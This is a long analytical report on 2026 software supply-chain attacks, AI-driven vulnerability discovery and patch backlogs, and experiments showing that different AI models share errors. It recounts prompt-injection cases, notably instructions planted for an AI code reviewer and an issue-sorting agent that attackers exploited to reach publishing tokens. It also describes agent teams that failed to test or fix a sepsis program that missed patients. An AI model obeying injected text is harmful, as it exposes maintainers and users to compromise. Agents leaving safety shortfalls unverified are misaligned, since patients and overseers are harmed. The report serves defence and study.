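Many people blamed the Trivy break-in on an autonomous AI attacker. The claim goes back to *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), a report for StepSecurity, which sells protection for release pipelines. The report describes a GitHub account of that name that attacked at least seven projects between 21 February and 2 March, including some from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The account's profile called it an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), the Open Source Security Foundation's warning to maintainers, also called the campaign autonomous.

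The evidence that no person was directing the account is thin. It consists of what the account said about itself and how it behaved. On one project, the account made six attempts in 18 hours and changed its approach between them. An agent could do this, but so could a patient person with a few scripts.

The bot's part in the Trivy break-in is also disputed. Sharma found that its code ran in Trivy's pipeline on 28 February, and that 19 minutes later someone used a stolen token to deface the project. BoostSecurity thinks that a different account, MegaGame10418, probably took the token the day before and that the bot's campaign then tested it. In ramimac's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a tracker, Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz rates as false the claim that the bot compromised Trivy, quoting Aqua's finding that the bot's behaviour differed from the other activity in its logs.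 Aqua's finding deserves the most weight because Aqua had those logs, though one person can run two accounts with different tools.

The bot, or whoever ran it, therefore probably used a token that someone else had stolen. The vandalism itself caused harm, because the intruder hid the Trivy project and deleted years of releases. In *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*, Robert describes trying several ways to install Trivy, all of which failed because they fetched the same deleted files. But none of these investigators attributes the poisoned scanner of 19 March, or the LiteLLM releases, to the bot.

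### Larger attacks later in the year

TeamPCP continued its attacks after March, and some of its later targets were bigger. McCarthy's tracker lists 323 packages from AntV (a family of charting tools), 32 packages from Red Hat's cloud services, the French model developer Mistral AI, and about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories. The theft from GitHub may matter most, because so many other projects build and publish their software there. In August, police arrested two alleged members, both from Perth, Australia.

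Checkmarx suffered repeated attacks. In May the attackers published a malicious version of its plugin for Jenkins, a program that runs release pipelines, and exposed about 500 installations. According to *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack* (McCarthy, 2026), this happened because Checkmarx had never fully shut out the intruders after March. Cline and Aqua had failed in the same way. Cline's altered release came eight days after Cline tried to revoke the exposed token, and Aqua's poisoned scanner came 18 days after Aqua's disclosure.

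Text from strangers can also be dangerous in a pipeline without an AI model. Trend Micro reports that in a later attack on the elementary-data package, a single comment on a pull request was enough to obtain a credential. In several of hackerbot-claw's attacks, ordinary scripts ran harmful text contained in the name of a file or branch. An agent widens this problem because it can mistake plain sentences for instructions, which a filter for suspicious characters will not catch.

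### The agent as entrance, the gateway as target

In the Cline attack, an agent gave the attackers a path to the publishing tokens. The LiteLLM attackers instead broke in through a conventional scanner and reached a gateway that many agents share.

Because of this difference, an organisation deciding which agents to worry about needs to consider both the disruption their loss would cause and what an attacker could reach by taking them over. Cline deleted its bug-sorting agent within half an hour of Khan's article, and no service stopped. The agent was not critical by the test of whether a service would fail before a substitute could take over. But an attacker who controlled it was two steps away from being able to change software on millions of machines. A company that ranks its agents only by the disruption their loss would cause would put this one near the bottom of the list.

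### Keeping secrets away from untrusted text

The Cline attack depended on an agent that read strangers' text, could run commands, and could be used to reach secrets. Cline called this arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. Its maintainers have removed the bug-sorting workflows and say any replacement will only read information. They have also stopped using the shared cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials.

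A reviewer who checked only the agent's own permissions would have seen limited access to the code and no publishing token, and would have missed the risk from the cache. The rule that an agent reading untrusted text should have no secrets has to cover everything its workflow shares with other workflows, including stored files. Khan also recommends a separate publishing identity for test versions, so that an attacker who steals those credentials still cannot release the finished product.

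A better model may resist prompt injection more often, but that resistance is hard to rely on. During the hackerbot-claw campaign, the attacker planted instructions for an AI code reviewer in a project called ambient-code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised both attempts and warned the maintainers, according to Sharma, whereas Khan's injection had worked on Opus 4.5 every time. The two attacks targeted different models with different text, so they do not show which model is safer in general. Ambient-code's workflow also restricted the reviewer to reading and commenting, so the attack would have failed even if the model had obeyed. This restriction follows the principle of least privilege, and it also protects against injections whose wording nobody has tested.

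Such limits leave more work for maintainers, because a bug-sorting agent that cannot run commands cannot check whether a reported bug is real. A project could instead let the agent run code on an isolated machine with no secrets, shared storage or network access. That takes more work to set up, and a person would still need to check reports that depend on an outside service.

### Publishing credentials that expire

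With short-lived credentials, the registry issues a fresh token for each release to an approved workflow. The token soon expires, so an attacker who copies it has to use it almost immediately. PyPI calls its version Trusted Publishers. At Cline, the exposed token still worked more than a week after the maintainers tried to revoke it, and the attackers may have had LiteLLM's fixed token for as long as five days. Both projects have since changed to short-lived credentials.

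FutureSearch says that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. Using it would have made the theft useless, provided the scanner ran in a different workflow from the one allowed to publish. But Trusted Publishers does not stop an attacker who controls the publishing workflow while it runs, as Cline's cache allowed. In later attacks, TeamPCP got inside release pipelines and produced malicious packages with valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. McCarthy stresses that the attackers did not forge this record; they compromised the build that it accurately described.

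Provenance would have been useful in both cases because the attackers went around the normal pipeline. The altered LiteLLM versions had no matching release on GitHub, and an installer that required a provenance record from LiteLLM's own workflow would have rejected them. A vulnerability scanner would probably not have helped. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* explains that scanners look for known flaws in software and do not establish who published it. The public vulnerability database OSV dates its entry on the Cline release, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), to 19 February, two days after Cline had replaced the release.

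Properly revoking the old tokens would have taken less work than dealing with the attack. Cline now confirms a revocation by testing that the credential no longer works, instead of checking a list.

### Pinned versions and waiting periods

A project pins a package by naming the exact version it will accept. PyPI estimated that about 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and took the newest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions.

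Pinning a component to a version number alone is weak protection, because on GitHub the component's owner can move a version label to different code. The attackers used this to poison Trivy versions that people had been using for years. A safer pin includes a hash, a fingerprint computed from the code, so that any change makes the installation fail. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the version and hash of every package in a project. A lock file protects only the project it belongs to. The FutureSearch engineer's project was pinned to an old, safe version of LiteLLM, but the malware arrived through the editor plugin.

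Pinning a version does not settle when to upgrade. PyPI suggests having the installer ignore new releases for a set period, such as three days. The altered LiteLLM remained available for two and a half hours, the altered Cline for about eight, and the poisoned Trivy component for roughly twelve, so a three-day wait would have avoided all of them. Faster detection could not have protected LiteLLM users as well. If someone had flagged the altered release in 14 minutes, as happened with Cline, and PyPI had removed it immediately, it would still have been downloaded about 11,000 times.

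One objection to waiting is that if everybody did it, nobody would notice the malware. The LiteLLM discovery partly supports this, since it depended on a user who installed the package within minutes. But StepSecurity's monitoring caught the Cline release without relying on user complaints, and PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan new packages. The delay to security fixes is a harder problem, because a company that waits three days for every update gives attackers three more days to exploit the flaws it would fix. PyPI advises letting security updates skip the wait, and two common updating tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already allow this.

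### Inventories of AI components

After an attack, a company has to find out whether it installed the bad version and which credentials that version could have read. Datadog advises checking every server, pipeline job and developer's computer, and replacing every exposed credential. This is slow unless the company keeps an up-to-date inventory of the software each system uses, including packages installed by other packages. FutureSearch's figure of 2,337 includes only tools that depend on LiteLLM directly, so the total number that contained it was higher.

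An inventory of the finished product would have missed much of what went wrong. LiteLLM's weak point was a scanner that ran only during release builds, FutureSearch's was an editor plugin on one laptop, and Cline's was an agent that was not part of the product. A useful entry for an agent would also record whose text it reads, which tools it can use, and which storage its workflow shares with other workflows. Someone would have to update the inventory whenever a maintainer adds a workflow, because a single change like Cline's on 21 December can make an earlier list wrong.

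## Security work that relies on AI: Project Glasswing and the rush to patch

The scanner that exposed LiteLLM was a security tool, and security tools often need deep access to the systems they protect. In July 2024 one of them, CrowdStrike's Falcon, crashed millions of computers with no attacker involved. Since April 2026, many companies that maintain widely used software have also relied on an AI model to find flaws in that software, and the resulting rush of fixes could also cause outages.

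### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

Falcon monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect every program as it starts and stop malware from writing to disk. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike tests new versions of Falcon at length. Between versions, it sends out small files describing new attack techniques so that it can protect customers quickly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one of these files. A definition added in February 2024 listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because the early files accepted any value for the 21st. On 19 July a new file required a specific value. Falcon tried to read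 an item that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was also designed as if Falcon supplied all 21.

The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The harm was much greater than that share suggests because Falcon's customers run many critical services. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early in start-up, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the correction. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online after ten days.

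This was a common-cause failure because the victims shared one supplier and received the same file. A second security product on the same computers would not have kept them running, and it would have added another program that could crash them.

CrowdStrike had not released these files in stages. It now does, and it lets customers choose when and where to install them.

### What Project Glasswing found

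Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because of its hacking ability. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more.

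Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results on 22 May: the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A partner bank used the project's model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

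Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and so run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

Anthropic sells Mythos Preview, but outsiders have checked some of the model's findings. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the open-source flaws that it had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. If Glasswing's partners relied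 on the model's own ratings, the number of serious flaws they found may be closer to 6,000 than 10,000.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. Its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, which could explain some of the gap.

### How much of this was new

Exploiting a flaw takes a different skill from finding one, because an attacker has to work out the exact input that turns a programming mistake into control of the machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The uncertainty is wide, from three to thirteen months, but the whole range is ahead of the trend.

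The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search rose at the same time, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reports that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This evidence is fairly weak, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase. VulnCheck describes a better example, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

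The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they received Mythos Preview's results. Of the five flaws the model reported, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a minor vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model had found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

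A model that can write a working attack helps defenders indirectly, because it can show that a flaw is real and save people from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI thinks that fewer false alarms and better ranking of flaws may be the model's main advantages in this work.

### From finding to fixing

In Anthropic's open-source programme, a Claude model first reports a candidate flaw. One of six outside security firms reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The project's maintainers read the report, design a fix and release it. Every organisation that uses the software then has to test the new version and install it. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for 2 November:

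| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. About 28,000 candidates, three quarters of the total, had reached neither a reviewer nor a maintainer. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 flaws that they had not yet reported to maintainers.

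In May the same dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the backlog of unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. If all new reports stopped, clearing it at the same pace would take almost four years. The real figure is probably lower, because some reports are false alarms, maintainers will decide not to fix others, and Anthropic misses some patches released without public notice.

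A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, also receive large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, Claude Opus 4.7 helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws. AI can speed up patch writing too, but in open-source projects a person still has to understand each change and take responsibility for it.

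The longer a flaw waits in the queue, the more time someone else has to find it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that had a patch before Anthropic reported them. Those flaws reached someone willing to fix them, but a criminal could have found them instead.

Once a patch is out, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. Operators who run the software are exposed until they install the patch, but installing it quickly leaves less time for testing. If an operator installs 20 patches a month and one in 200 causes an outage, it would have an average of one outage every ten months. A recent release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. If all the operator's suppliers issued five times as many patches, it would have an outage every two months. If it also cut its testing and the failure rate doubled, it would have one every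 month.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency. The FAA outage grounded aircraft for hours. So many outages in one week raised suspicions of an attack or an AI malfunction. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. In a separate event that month, attackers broke into an unclassified CIA system.

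Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI and partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. That upgrade may have had nothing to do with security. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching. Only one of the five outages therefore has an official link to the rush to patch, and its link to AI is indirect, through the flaws that AI tools have helped to uncover. The five large outages came within a week, but, as in September, close timing alone does not prove a link.

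Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, nevertheless expects more outages. *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he told CBS organisations were patching "at a pace we have never seen before" and had less time to test, which was riskiest on older systems. His explanation is plausible, since CrowdStrike's file was also a small, urgent security update that reached customers without enough testing. But it suits Microsoft, because it directs attention to AI and old infrastructure instead of the company's own testing.

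### Could defenders keep up without these models?

The June directive, which took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, tested this only lightly, because the model had been released only three days earlier. The search for new flaws could probably have paused without much harm, since maintainers already had about 1,500 reported flaws to fix in the meantime.

Teams that needed working exploits, for instance to check whether an intruder could get through their defences, had more to lose. Epoch AI lists results from the security company Irregular's benchmark of simulated attacks. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. By this measure, a team that could go back to Mythos Preview would have lost about a fifth of Mythos 5's success rate, and a team left with Opus 4.8 would have lost more than half.

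Security teams' accounts suggest that losing the models would slow their work considerably. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) in under three weeks. At the old pace, the same work would take about 17 times as long. But the company had used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so losing one supplier would have disrupted it much less than losing both. The estimate also comes from a company that sells AI security products.

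Dependence on AI is most urgent in work that cannot wait. When Mythos Preview helped the bank stop the fraudulent transfer, it had to be available before the money left. An agent that sorts a security team's incoming alerts is also critical, because the team cannot set the alerts aside while it finds a substitute. An agent that searches old code for flaws is usually not critical, because the search can be delayed.

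This could change as attackers get better models. In May, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If criminals can search for flaws continuously, a defender who stops searching for two weeks may let them find one first.

### Proofs that last without the model

A patch keeps working when the model that found the flaw is offline, and so does a mathematical proof that a program is free of certain flaws. These proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had produced such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem.

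The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but cannot try every input. The researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into precise statements that a program will not crash on any input of up to 64 MB. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and the Rocq Prover, a conventional program, checked every step. A wrong proof fails the check, so users do not have to trust Claude's reasoning.

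The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text.

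These proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is much rarer in servers and personal computers than x86, but that limit may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that experts and AI models produced together, covering a whole x86 program running on Linux.

A more basic limit is that a proof establishes only what its specification states. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the wolfSSL certificate flaw supports their argument. It let forgeries through without causing a crash, so a proof that the library never crashes would not have ruled it out.

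Each proof also covers only one compiled version of a program. When maintainers change the code, somebody has to update the proof, and at roughly 600,000 lines per program nobody could do that by hand. If Claude were unavailable, users could safely stay on the proven version, but the maintainers would have to delay the next release or publish it without a proof. They depend on the model only when they change the code, while a team that uses an agent to sort alerts depends on it continuously.

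### The case that agents make software less fragile

Shared dependencies spread repairs as well as failures. When wolfSSL's maintainers corrected one mistake, they made a fix available for billions of devices. A given version of a program has a limited number of flaws, and each correct fix removes one permanently. Defenders can also search their code for flaws before releasing it, while attackers can't see it.

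Curl suggests that this search may come close to finishing. Epoch AI treats Mythos Preview's single minor finding there as a sign that earlier AI tools were already good. It also suggests that repeated scanning can use up most of the flaws that current tools can find. If other projects reached the same state, the rush of 2026 would end once the backlog was cleared. Anthropic similarly predicts that the present is an interim period before developers catch most bugs ahead of release. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further and argues that cheap proofs could free security from the race to patch. Existing software would then remain just as safe if every AI supplier had an outage.

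One objection is that agents now write much of the world's new code and so keep adding flaws. The same models can check that code before anyone uses it, which is a convincing reply where a company controls its own releases, as Mozilla does. It is less convincing for old systems, where installing a fix can itself cause an outage, and for open-source projects with few maintainers. Those projects had the most to gain from Glasswing, but in November they were still receiving reports about seven times as fast as they were fixing them.

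## Experiments on whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A second AI supplier keeps a service running through an outage, but it does not protect against a mistake that both suppliers' models make. Likewise, a second model that reviews the first one's code, or a second scanner that searches for flaws, does not help when it makes the same mistake as the first. The benefit of a second model therefore depends on how often both make the same mistakes. Software engineers first tested for shared mistakes among human programmers.

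### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two will both fail on only one input in a million. By 1986, Airbus was already using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. That year, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such failures are independent.

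Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the tests differed between programs so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

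Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 127 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults turned up at both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

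Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. They added that UCLA's own experiment had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson correctly answered, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that UCLA had counted faults in the code, not failures on the same input, and so had never tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

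They never claimed that the method is useless, though their result is sometimes read that way. In their data, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the rate to about 0.000001, so the voting systems failed about 40 times as often as the theory predicted.

### Measuring agreement between wrong answers

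Studies of language models often use multiple-choice questions, where two models can be wrong in the same way or in different ways. Suppose two models, X and Y, answer ten questions with four options each:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D | A | B |
| Model X | A | B | C | D | A | B | D | A | C | D |
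| Model Y | A | B | C | D | A | C | C | A | C | A |

Both models are wrong on questions 8, 9 and 10, and they give the same wrong answer on two of those three, so their agreement when both are wrong is 67%. Each question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match 33% of the time. The score corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.5. A score of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance, and 1 would mean that the models always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

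Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a similar correction but include the questions that models get right. X and Y agree on seven of the ten. Each is right 60% of the time, so independent models would agree on

0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4) / 3 = 0.41

of the questions. The corrected score is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.49. The full version of the measure uses the probability that a model assigns to every option instead of only its chosen answer.

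For code review, it is more relevant how often both models are wrong on the same question, whether or not their answers match, because a fault gets through whenever the model writing the code makes it and the model reviewing the code misses it. X and Y are both wrong on three of the ten questions, compared with an expected 1.6 if their errors were independent. With only ten questions, this difference could easily be due to chance, so the published studies use thousands.

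### What the quiz studies found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

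Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. If the trend continues, switching to a better model would reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder for another good model to catch.

The chance figure assumes that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, but exam writers deliberately include plausible wrong answers. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. Such questions would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors, which could explain part of the trend. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend, but that check does not rule out bad answer keys.

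Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement is presumably justified, because some of those applicants were unsuitable. Similarly, a security flaw that one company's model overlooks is more likely to remain at other companies, and an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them.

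### Tests on code

Two studies from 2026 tested models on tasks closer to what agents do. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then counted how many tests each pair of remaining programs both failed. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. On average, 65.9% of pairs exceeded that number by a statistically significant margin, and 71.8% did on unusual inputs, such as the largest size allowed.

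Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so a company that wants varied programs has to use different models.

In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, the opposite of what the quiz studies found. Both findings can be true because the quiz studies counted matching wrong answers, while this study counted failures on the same test. The strongest of its 12 models were also well behind those that companies use in late 2026. It is still unclear whether better models fail more alike.

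*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, running 23 models between them. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. In tests on a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

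The main shared mistake was in geometry. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Programs written by different agents in different languages made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

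Ron and colleagues stress that voting still helped, since the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which any two good ones can outvote. Without it, the single-program average was about 173, so a team that had already removed its worst program would gain much less from voting. Still, 68% of groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

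### Why errors overlap

Even models with nothing in common would fail on some of the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.0025% of them. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of the total, which is 100 times as often. The students in the 1986 experiment had no common training data beyond textbooks and courses, and this kind of difficulty probably accounts for much of their result.

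Language models are also likely to make similar mistakes because developers use similar methods and train them on much of the same public text and code, so a common misconception reaches all of them. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that a different network design did not seem to be enough to remove it.

Some models are built on the same base model. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extends a text model to handle images, gave the same answer on 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. A developer can also train a new model on an older model's answers, which copies mistakes along with knowledge. Customers may not know about these connections. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although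 the models had no publicly stated relationship.

All of these are common causes in the beta-factor model used earlier for outages. Changing supplier removes some of them, such as a shared base model, but does not change the difficulty of the task or most of the training data.

### When one model checks another's code

Suppose a coding agent makes 100 faults and a reviewing model catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. If 30 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it catches none of those but 80% of the other 70, then 44 get through. Raising its catch rate on the other 70 to 95% would still leave about 34. Beyond a certain point, using a reviewer with different weaknesses helps more than using one that is better overall.

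For example, a reviewer that made the same circle mistake would approve the faulty program, and if it also wrote the tests, the program would pass them. In a vote, two programs with this fault would outvote a correct one.

A second review by the same model has some value, because models vary from one run to the next. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings. If both reviews contain the same number of findings, about a third of each is missing from the other. Some of the extra findings will be false alarms, and neither review will find what the model consistently misses.

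*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. An agent that follows a reviewer's mistaken advice may break a working program. For this reason, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which tests Claude and Codex on each other's work, evaluates the final program and separately counts the faults the reviewer fixes and those it introduces.

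Shared errors can also distort a company's estimate of how good its agent is. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others without an answer key, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared errors as correct. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. Hiding which model wrote an answer would not remove this bias, because the bias comes from similar knowledge rather than name recognition.

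### Teams in which no agent takes responsibility

Companies increasingly split large jobs among several agents, often copies of one model. Agents with the same information tend to make the same choice, which can be a problem even when the choice is sensible. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents chose between two services, A and B, after learning that A was working again. In some runs, all nine chose A and left B idle. If each had chosen A with 81% probability, they would have completed 7.3 jobs on average, more than when all nine chose A. The rush to one backup supplier during an outage, described earlier, is a similar problem.

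Dividing the work can also mean that nobody checks the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements. Each treated patient cost $4,000 and each untreated patient cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, though 28 had sepsis.

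With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On another task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or from the team's result on a different task.

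The teams' programs scored lower on safety but saved money, so they were not simply worse. However, the transcripts suggest that the teams did not deliberately trade safety for savings. Their agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in safety scores. The link was weaker for the recommender, where they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

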